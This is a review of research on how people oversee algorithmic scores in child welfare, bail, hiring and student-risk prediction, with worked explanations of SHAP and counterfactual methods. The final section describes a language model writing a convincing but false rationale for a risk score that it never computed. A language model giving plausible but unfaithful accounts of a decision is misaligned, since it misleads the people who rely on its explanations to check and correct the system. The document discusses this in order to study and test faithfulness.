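*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared child welfare workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. That policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who had the score but could override it, screened in about 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the gaps as 17.9 points for the policy and 7.1 for the workers.

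Part of this difference depends on the rule the algorithm is assumed to follow when deciding alone. The cutoff of 15 gives the algorithm a wider gap than almost any other cutoff from 10 to 20, although the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cutoff in that range. When Fogliato and colleagues kept the total number of investigations the same, the gap was 15 points for the algorithm alone and 9 for the workers.

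Workers did not set out to correct for race case by case. They screened in some Black children whom the algorithm would have screened out, and screened out others whom it would have screened in. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently for Black and white families. Workers seem instead to have discounted facts they considered out of date. One said that a prison sentence ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today", according to a GroupLens (2022) blog post. If more Black families have such records, ignoring old ones will narrow the gap even if the worker never thinks about race.

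A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because the children's actual risks may differ. In the original data, the algorithm alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

Comparing the workers with an algorithm acting alone also leaves out the more practical question of whether introducing the tool widened or narrowed the gap. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the algorithm-alone policy purely theoretical, since the county never meant to use the tool that way. They compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Before then, workers were 11 points more likely to screen in a report about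 a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points, mostly among high-risk reports. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool. Fogliato and colleagues, using a shorter period, found that its introduction left the gap unchanged.

These findings are compatible. The algorithm alone would have produced the widest gap, and workers with the tool produced a gap no wider than workers without it did. In the Colorado trial, too, Grimon and Mills found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

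### Kentucky's bail reform

Judges in Kentucky widened the racial gap through their use of discretion. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants with a low or moderate risk score. The score added up points for risk factors, with 0 to 5 counting as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges could override the recommendation but had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal.

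The recommendation had a large effect at first, although it gave judges no new information, since most already used the risk levels before the reform. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it.

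In an earlier paper, from 2019, Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Fogliato and colleagues, who summarize the paper, add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely.

Differences between counties in how often judges follow a recommendation can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In a hypothetical example, judges in one county follow a recommendation for leniency 90% of the time, and judges in another follow it 50% of the time. If 80% of white defendants appear in the first county and 80% of Black defendants in the second, 82% of white defendants will get the lenient decision but only 58% of Black defendants will. In Kentucky, the differences between counties added to the unequal treatment by individual judges.

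Some judges may have had private information that justified a harsher decision. But this would explain the whole pattern only if the information counted against Black defendants more often than against white defendants with similar scores. Override rates alone cannot rule that out. Hoffman and colleagues could check outcomes for the hires they studied, but researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The Kentucky evidence is therefore strong on whom the overrides harmed, but weaker on whether the judges misjudged the risk.

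By the start of 2016, the reform had also lost more than half of its initial effect, the law professor Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The Intercept reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores. Judges in both Kentucky and Virginia varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

### Monitors with nothing to add

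Laws often require a person to check an algorithm's output in the hope of catching its worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Each participant predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American teenagers on a maths test. They saw a short profile of each teenager and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their recommendations were almost identical. Some participants had to accept the recommendation, while the others could change it.

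People who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, and their changes made the predictions slightly worse. Their final predictions missed the true result by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who could not change it. They changed only 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles, but 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did change a very inaccurate recommendation, they also moved it less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for those with smaller errors).

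These differences are small, largely because of the experiment's design. The profile contained exactly the information the model used. The model's large errors were usually about teenagers who had done much better or worse than others with the same profile, which participants could not have predicted from the profile. Participants also did not find out how accurate their predictions had been, so they could not learn when to leave the recommendation alone. The experiment shows that permission to override is not enough to catch large errors, though an Allegheny worker with a caller on the phone might still catch them.

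### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The four settings differ in what people knew, what they found out later and whether anyone checked their overrides.

| Setting | Information beyond the score | Feedback on outcomes | Check on overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tests | Interviews and résumés | Little, as managers rarely supervised their hires | Managers could choose freely | Shorter tenure |
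| Allegheny | The call and correct family records | None | A supervisor had to approve overrides of flags | Workers caught many scores that were too low |
| Kentucky | Details of the case | Only for released defendants | Judges gave a reason, with no oversight | Wider racial gap |
| Swiss experiment | None | None | None | Slightly larger errors |

The evidence best supports overriding a score when the professional has information that is separate from the model's data. Such information is the most likely reason the Allegheny workers caught errors and the Swiss participants, who lacked it, missed them. To be useful, the information must also be relevant to the outcome. Interviews gave the hiring managers plenty of impressions but apparently little that predicted who would stay. A student's remark that she has applied to transfer meets both conditions better than an advisor's feeling that she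 seems committed.

The case for feedback rests more on reasoning than on evidence. None of these studies varied it, and Allegheny's workers did well even though, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, they never learned what happened to the families. Still, a recruiter who never hears that her favourite hires left within a month has no reason to doubt her judgment. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how their hires turn out. Feedback must also cover both kinds of error. A judge hears about a released defendant who commits a crime but not about a detained one who would have stayed out of trouble, so experience alone can teach her to be too harsh.

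The effect of requiring professionals to give reasons seems to depend on whether anyone reads them. Judges in Kentucky had to state a reason but had no oversight, and they still overrode the recommendation unevenly. In Allegheny, supervisors who overrode a mandatory flag had to document and review their reasons, and Cheng and colleagues found that they still overrode it for 21% of flagged children. But other differences between judges and hotline staff could explain the contrast, and no study has tested the requirement by itself.

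Requiring professionals to give reasons only when they disagree with a score makes agreeing easier. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff in Catalonia who use a score for prisoners' risk of reoffending agree with it 96.8% of the time. Their screen already shows the system's assessment, with one button to confirm it and another to change it. Some of that agreement would occur anyway, but staff can correct few mistakes when they override the score so rarely.

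Written reasons also let an institution check which kinds of override work. A college could group the cases in which advisors overrode a low risk score by the reason they gave, such as "says she is transferring" or "seemed unhappy", and see how many students in each group enrolled again. If students who "seemed unhappy" return as often as others with the same score who received the same help, advisors should stop overriding the score for that reason.

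## Hiring teams and over-reliance

A recruiter can catch a bad recommendation only if she reads the application closely enough to see what is wrong with it. That takes time, and the more often the tool is right, the less often a close reading finds an error. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this problem mathematically and then tested the model on professional recruiters.

### A model of declining effort

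In the model, an applicant is either good or bad, and the recruiter wants to hire the good ones and reject the rest. A tool gives her a signal, *s*, between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good applicants and low for bad ones. She can act on the signal alone or check the application herself at a cost, *C*, which always reveals whether the applicant is good. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so a cost of 0.2 is a fifth of that value.

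If the signal leaves her 90% sure that Tom would be a good hire, her expected payoff from hiring him unchecked is 0.9. Checking guarantees the right decision but lowers her payoff by 0.2, which leaves 0.8, so she doesn't check. If she were only 60% sure, she would expect 0.6 without a check and 0.8 with one, so she would check. In general, she checks only when the probability that an applicant is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, or between 20% and 80% here.

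The tool's precision, *a*, determines how informative the signal is. The chance that a good applicant gets a signal below some value *x* is *x* to the power *a*, and a bad applicant has the same chance of a signal above 1 − *x*. At a precision of 1 the signal is pure noise. If half of all applicants are good, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the applicant is good = [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] to the power (*a* − 1)

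At a precision of 2, the probability that an applicant is good equals the signal. The recruiter therefore checks everyone with a signal between 0.2 and 0.8 and trusts the tool about the rest. A good applicant has a 4% chance (0.2 squared) of a signal below 0.2, in which case she wrongly rejects him. A bad applicant has the same chance of a signal above 0.8, in which case she wrongly hires him, so she is right 96% of the time overall. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of precision.

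| Precision (*a*) | Accuracy of the tool alone | Applicants she checks | Joint accuracy | Payoff after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

A more precise tool makes fewer mistakes, but it also moves more applicants outside the range that the recruiter checks. Up to a precision of about 2.5, the joint accuracy of the recruiter and the tool falls, because skipping those checks loses more accuracy than the better tool adds. Beyond that, the tool is accurate enough that joint accuracy rises back towards 100%.

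Joint accuracy leaves out the effort the recruiter saves. The last column includes it and rises at every step, so she is always better off with a better tool, but her employer may not be. If the employer cares only about hiring mistakes, it should prefer a precision of 1.5 to one of 2.5, but it may prefer 2.5 if it can give her other useful work in the time she saves.

The least realistic assumption is that checking never fails. Because of it, a useless tool leads to perfect decisions in the first row, where the recruiter checks everybody. Dell'Acqua notes that if checks could fail, a useless tool would no longer do as well as a perfect one, though accuracy could still dip for tools between the two. The same assumption makes algorithm aversion harmless in the model, because a recruiter who underrates the tool only checks more often. Real recruiters who distrust a good tool may replace its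 answer with a worse one of their own.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience through an online platform. He paid them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' decisions against the test results.

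Recruiters were randomly assigned a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was always right, or no tool. The instructions included their tool's accuracy. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

The table adds the effects that Dell'Acqua estimated to the averages for recruiters without a tool.

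| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better tool, which is consistent with the model. But they did not open significantly more sections of the application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same facts.

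The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in plain accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The confidence-weighted measure runs from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (right and extremely confident). Recruiters with the weaker tool scored higher on it (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments), but they may have been better at knowing when they were right without making better decisions. The paper's abstract reports that they learned to work with the tool, yet their advantage over recruiters without one was about three points in both halves of the scored task.

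The model also does not clearly predict that recruiters would do better with the weaker tool. A tool that is right 85% of the time has a precision of about 2.7. With a checking cost of 0.2, the model gives a joint accuracy of 96.0% for the weaker tool and 95.9% for the better one. With a checking cost of 0.3, recruiters would be more accurate with the better tool, at about 93% compared with 91%.

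Recruiters apparently followed the better tool 74% of the time and the weaker one only 53%, but the second figure is puzzling. To agree with the weaker tool so rarely and still be right 75% of the time, they would have had to catch about 24 of its 25 mistakes in every 100 applications. That is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. They probably did follow the better tool more often, but the 53% may not measure how often they followed the weaker one.

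### Collins's reply

In *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes this account and compares it with the paper's tables, which do not support it. Recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

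Collins argues mainly that these recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed the tool's recommendations, and the tables confirm this. Recruiters with the better tool made about 11 fewer correct decisions per 100 than they would have by always following it. Those with the perfect tool made 15 fewer, even though they were told in their instructions that it was right in more than 99% of cases. These results show under-reliance, although the experiment is best known as evidence of over-reliance. Recruiters may have made both mistakes, accepting some bad recommendations and rejecting a larger number of good ones.

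Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate. The instructions for the two tools differed in wording as well as in the percentages. For example, the better tool had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", and the company was "very pleased" with one and only "pleased" with the other, so nobody can tell which of these differences the recruiters responded to. He is more optimistic that the result for time would replicate.

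Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable for Dell'Acqua's task, in which recruiters had a short file and could not interview candidates or call their former managers. They had little private information that could justify overriding the tool. The employer also knew exactly how accurate each tool was, which real hiring teams seldom do.

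Dell'Acqua argues that expertise still matters, because recruiters who considered themselves very experienced gained more from the weaker tool than the others (3.1 points compared with 0.4). They also gained less from the perfect tool (10.9 points compared with 16.8). Both results would make sense if experienced recruiters trust their own judgment more, whether or not they should, but both differences could be due to chance.

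### Following a biased recommendation

A hiring team that follows a tool can also adopt its biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in an experiment led from the University of Washington, with 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios. The participants were Americans who used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People sometimes describe them as professional recruiters, but they did not need any hiring experience. The most common answer, given by 39%, was that they had a little.

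In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Names and club memberships suggested that two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four were about equally qualified, according to 40 people who had rated their work histories beforehand. The fifth candidate, also a man, was clearly unqualified. Participants saw no recommendations in their first scenario. In the next three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased.

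Participants showed no significant preference for white or non-white candidates when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, participants favoured those 91% of the time. Participants' choices also matched the AI's almost exactly when its bias was moderate. For high-status jobs, an AI that favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases led participants to favour them in 75%.

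Participants could match a severely biased AI quite easily. They had to choose three people and only four were qualified, so any three qualified men included two from one group and one from the other. Anyone who accepted both of the AI's recommendations and added a third qualified man would favour the group it preferred.

The four men were equally qualified, so participants who accepted the AI's choices were not over-relying on it in the usual sense, which would mean hiring worse people. They may have used the AI to break a tie. A recruiter could defend each decision separately, even though together they would amount to racial discrimination. The experiment does not show whether people would follow a biased AI that recommended a clearly weaker candidate.

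The time limit may have made the AI more influential, because participants with more time might have found a reason to prefer one candidate. But the researchers chose the four-minute limit to resemble real screening, and it allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took only 20 seconds per application without a tool. Some participants still read carelessly, choosing the unqualified man in 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios. The researchers excluded those scenarios, along with another 429 that were affected by an error in the recommendations.

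Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched racial stereotypes, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed their choices by 49% on average. Perhaps they missed the second kind of bias because it was less familiar. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need testing in a new experiment.

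Some participants first took an implicit association test, which in this case measured how quickly they linked race with social status. Employers already use such tests in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first led participants to select candidates who went against stereotypes 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without helping people resist a biased tool. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

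### When the tool is the better judge

Following a tool is a mistake only if the recruiter would have done better using her own judgment. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared a tool's scores with recruiters' scores by following real applicants for a year. More than 3,000 people had applied for jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators in the United States, and many were invited to record answers to five interview questions. A widely used commercial tool scored 1,019 of these interviews from the transcripts alone, and four professional recruiters scored the same interviews by watching or listening to them.

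About 12 months later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. Those whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Among people who had been unemployed, the difference in the chance of having found work was 7.9 points for the AI scores and 1.2 for the recruiters' scores. For holding a senior job title, it was 6.1 points for the AI scores and −1.2 for the recruiters' scores. Avery and colleagues describe the AI scores as generally at least twice as predictive, which slightly overstates the difference for new jobs and understates it for the other two outcomes.

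When the researchers used both scores to predict new jobs, the recruiters' scores barely improved the predictions. Suppose Tom's recruiter gives his recorded interview 2 out of 5 and the tool gives it 4. On this evidence, she should rely mostly on the tool's score, because averaging the two will usually make the prediction worse. The managers whose exceptions to job tests led to shorter tenure made a similar mistake.

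But even the better score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. If Tom has told his recruiter that he is moving to another city in four months, that matters far more than any interview score. A separate score based on applicants' CVs also improved the prediction, so a recruiter should not treat the interview score as a complete assessment.

The recruiters never saw the AI scores, so the study shows whether they or the tool predicted better, but not whether they would have followed the tool. The outcomes are also only rough measures of quality, since a new job shows that an employer wanted the applicant but not that the applicant did the job well. Most Fortune 100 companies use the tool's interview platform, so some applicants may have found work partly because another employer saw a similar AI score. That would make the tool seem better at identifying good applicants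 than it is.

Avery and colleagues found several possible reasons for the recruiters' weaker predictions. The recruiters' scores for later questions had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, which suggests that they formed an impression early and kept it. They also gave nearly half of all applicants a score between 3 and 4 out of 5, and their scores became less predictive as the day went on.

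Relying on the tool would also have changed who reached the shortlist. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter of applicants but 48% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up about 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. A recruiter who follows a tool may therefore make hiring either more equal or less equal, depending on the tool and on what she would have done without it.

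A better score does not necessarily give the employer better hires, because some applicants refuse to record an interview. Only 40% of those invited to record an interview completed one, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. The recorded format also deterred highly qualified applicants.

### When software gathers the evidence

Recruiters can also let AI conduct the interview and make the hiring decision themselves. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test of language and analytical skills.

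Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.7% received job offers, compared with 8.7% of those interviewed by people. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to start a job and stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

After an AI interview, recruiters put less weight on the interview score and more on the language test than they did for applicants they had interviewed themselves. They may have trusted the AI's interviews less, or they may have given extra weight to their own because they had met the applicant and formed an impression. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the only human interviews recruiters reviewed were their own. Researchers could test this by asking recruiters to assess interviews conducted by a colleague.

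It is also unclear whether the change in weights improved hiring. The AI interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more useful information, which could explain the better results on its own. But if personal impressions mislead recruiters, giving more weight to a test could also help.

AI can influence a decision even earlier, by shaping what recruiters ask and read. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT. Most felt they alone controlled hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said his team did not use AI for "real decisions in hiring", but the team used it to turn a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and a rubric for scoring candidates.

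Others let AI narrow the field or summarize the evidence. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent approved, but she still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager may reject the candidate because of it, and comparing final decisions with the AI's recommendations would miss that influence.

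A recruiter who relies on summaries loses some of her private information. If an AI score and an AI summary come from the same interview transcript, she may also double count the evidence by treating a favourable summary as independent support for a high score.

Some recruiters also worried about losing their skills. One junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to do her job without it. In Dell'Acqua's model, losing the skill to judge an application would raise the cost of checking it. With a precision of 2, raising that cost from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces joint accuracy from 96% to 91%.

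These interviews are good evidence of how recruiters see their work, but not of how often AI changes whom they hire. Only 19 of the 560 people Surati and colleagues contacted took part, and the other three participants came through personal contacts and referrals. All 22 were already using generative AI. Some said recruiters had begun to rely more on gut instinct because applicants now use AI to polish their résumés. A hiring team may therefore accept an AI summary too readily and still give too much weight to a hunch.

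### Applicants no recruiter sees

Over-reliance usually concerns how a recruiter responds to a recommendation, but a recruiter with a very large number of applicants may never respond to most recommendations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that had used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. A model compared each applicant's play with that of people already in the job and marked the applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

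On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because each position attracted about 2,400 applications and they consider it infeasible for people to review them all. But they did not see what employers did next, so they don't know how many of these applications a person reviewed. They cite another study, with smaller groups of applicants, in which people shortlisted 18% to 31% of those ranked in the bottom half.

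An employer might be able to have the rejected applications read. One person could look through 1,000 short files in less than six hours at 20 seconds each, the time Dell'Acqua's recruiters took without a tool. A careful review would take much longer, and few employers would pay for it if they expected to find only a handful of good applicants. The cost of checking can therefore lead an employer to ignore a whole category of people before any recruiter has judged them.

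The filter also affected racial groups differently. American regulators look for a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often, together with a statistically significant difference. About 11% of the positions with enough data met this standard for harm to Black applicants. Combining all positions hid the problem, because no group's overall selection rate fell below the four-fifths line. If nobody reads the rejected applications, recruiters cannot correct such a disparity through individual overrides, so someone has to examine the results for each position.

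When several employers use the same vendor, the same person can also be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average 41.8% chance of rejection, only about two people in 10,000 would have been rejected for all ten. The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for every job. But the vendor reused game results for up to 330 days, and some employers shared the same model. If an applicant played badly because of illness that day, several employers could reject that person without their recruiters knowing the reason.

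## How a score can be explained

Recruiters often see candidates ranked without an explanation. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) started from a vendor's advertisement for a recruiting dashboard. The top candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates ranked below, and nothing on the screen explained why. For an experiment with 410 human resources managers in Germany, they rebuilt the screen and made three further versions. One listed the important features behind the ranking, one had a "What if?" panel with changes that would affect the ranking, and one listed the criteria the system applied to everyone.

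These panels are examples of feature attribution, counterfactual explanation and a summary of the whole model. An institution can also choose a model simple enough to read, or have a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, write out reasons for a score.

### Dividing a score among the facts

A *feature attribution* divides a score among the facts that raised or lowered it, and is usually shown as a short list or a bar chart. A well-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

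Suppose a college's model predicts the risk of dropping out from only two facts, whether a student has missed a payment and whether the student has low grades. For a typical student, who pays on time and has ordinary grades, the predicted risk is 20%, which is also the college's average. A missed payment alone raises the predicted risk to 30%, low grades alone raise it to 25%, and both together raise it to 45%. Maya, another invented student, has missed a payment and has low grades.

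The two facts add 10 and 5 points separately but 25 together, so there is no obvious way to divide the rise. The Shapley method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each fact adds. If the payment comes first, it adds 10 points (from 20% to 30%) and the grades then add 15. If the grades come first, they add 5 points and the payment then adds 20. The payment's average is therefore 15 points and the grades' is 10, which sum to the full 25-point rise because every order starts at 20% and ends at 45%.

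For any number of facts, *n*, the points for fact *i* are

sum over every *S* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is any group of facts that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, |*S*| is the number of facts in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only those facts. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. In Maya's case, it is one half for each order. The number of groups doubles with every added fact and passes a million at 20 facts, so software usually estimates the answer.

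Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide a score that meets three conditions. The points must add up to the score, a missing fact must get no points, and a fact's points must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before. An advisor can still misread the result. If she sees 15 points for the missed payment, she may assume that Maya's risk would have been 30% without it, but the model would have given 25%. The model adds 10 of the 25 points only when both facts are present, and the method splits those 10 points equally between them.

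The points also depend on what the software does when it leaves a fact out. In Maya's case it substituted a typical value, but it could instead average over the students who share the facts it has kept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice between these methods as often the most consequential one. For example, a model might ignore payments and give a score of 30% to anyone with low grades and 20% to everyone else. Students who miss payments often have low grades too, so their average score might be 26%. Averaging would then give the missed payment 3 points and the low grades 7, even though the model never used the payment. Substituting typical values would give them 0 and 10.

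### Naming a change that would alter the score

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the facts that would have changed the score. If the red group starts at 30%, Maya's advisor might read, "If this student had paid on time, her risk would have been 25% and her flag yellow." With ordinary grades, her flag would still have been red, because the missed payment alone leaves her at 30%. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed the method for automated decisions. It specifies that all other facts stay constant and that the change should be as small as possible.

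To find the smallest change, the software has to compare unlike things, such as one late payment and half a grade point. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the data have no natural common scale, so someone has to choose one. A counterfactual can also leave out a fact that counted heavily. Maya's does not mention her grades, which account for 10 of her 25 points. Showing several counterfactuals would help, but Barocas and colleagues note that enough of them would reveal a model the vendor wants to keep secret.

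### Why neither shows a cause or a remedy

Maya may have missed the payment because her mother lost her job. In that case, the trouble at home might make her leave, and the missed payment is only a sign of it. If a charity pays the bill, the model's output will fall to 25%, but Maya's real chance of leaving may hardly change. Her attribution and her counterfactual both describe the model correctly, but neither contains any information about her mother's job.

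*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* makes the same point with the example of a man who trusts someone because she is a Capricorn. He would not trust her if she had another star sign, but that is a fact about his beliefs, not about Capricorns.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes changing a prediction from improving the outcome it predicts. In its example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A counterfactual explanation might recommend having fewer symptoms, which a visitor could achieve by taking cough drops. The hospital would then admit him even though he was just as infectious.

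Real actions also change several facts at once. Maya could take evening shifts to pay her bill and then fail a course because she has less time to study, even though the counterfactual held her grades fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that acting on the nearest counterfactual can take more effort than necessary, or even be impossible, for reasons like this.

Attributions can also mislead about the direction of an effect. Grades depend on a student's ability and the difficulty of her courses. Of two students with the same grades, the one taking harder courses is probably stronger, so a model may subtract risk for hard courses. An advisor who sees "hard courses: −4" might conclude that hard courses keep students enrolled. *cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses facts like course difficulty, which matter because they help interpret another fact, in this case grades. A fact that does lower the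 risk of dropping out can also get negative points, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Whether an explanation says a factor raised or lowered someone's score can depend on who else is in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a score equal to one number minus the square of another. For a person whose second number is 4, the explanation assigns that number −3 points if everyone's second numbers are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The model and the person are the same in both cases, and raising the second number would lower the score in both.

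To learn what would help, a college needs to estimate the effect of the help. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, compared predicting an outcome with estimating the effect of help, using an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th among the facts that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that accounted for differences in the bonus's estimated effect. The estimates changed considerably when the researchers refitted their models, so the exact ranks mean little. Even so, a counsellor choosing whom to offer a bonus would have needed a different list of facts from the one that best predicted time out of work.

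### Describing the whole model

Attributions and counterfactuals explain one person's score, while a summary of the whole model describes how it scores people in general. The summary might, for example, rank facts by how far each one moves a student's score, up or down, on average. Such a ranking can be a poor guide to an individual. If a leave of absence adds 40 points for one student in 100 and nothing for the others, it averages only 0.4 points and ranks below a fact that moves every score by one point. That student's advisor would not learn from the summary that the leave dominated his score.

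If a model is simple enough, the institution can show the model itself. Kentucky's points-based bail score was close to this. A judge with such a points table can calculate any defendant's score by hand and see what would change it, without relying on a separate explanation that could be wrong. A formula with 80 inputs can have the same simple form as one with five, but it is too long for an advisor to work through between appointments. Even a short points table shows only what predicts the outcome, so, like other explanations, it can't establish what causes the outcome or what would improve it.

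### True to the model or merely convincing

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. It gives the example of a judge who believes she has read a model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend, when the explanation does not reflect those reasons.

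A written rationale can easily fail in this way. Suppose the college gives a language model Maya's file and her score of 45%, and asks for an explanation. It writes, "Maya has missed several lectures this month and may be feeling disconnected from campus." That may well be true, and an advisor would expect a reason like it, but the risk model uses only payments and grades, not attendance. The language model had no access to the calculation, and gave a likely reason for a student to leave. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

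The college can test the rationale by changing the facts and running the risk model again. When Maya's attendance is changed to perfect, her score stays at 45%, so the stated reason is false. When her payment is changed to on time, the score drops to 25%, so the rationale left out the most important fact. This kind of test can miss a fact the model used, because if either of two facts is enough to turn a flag red, removing one changes nothing. Researchers have devised several other tests, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

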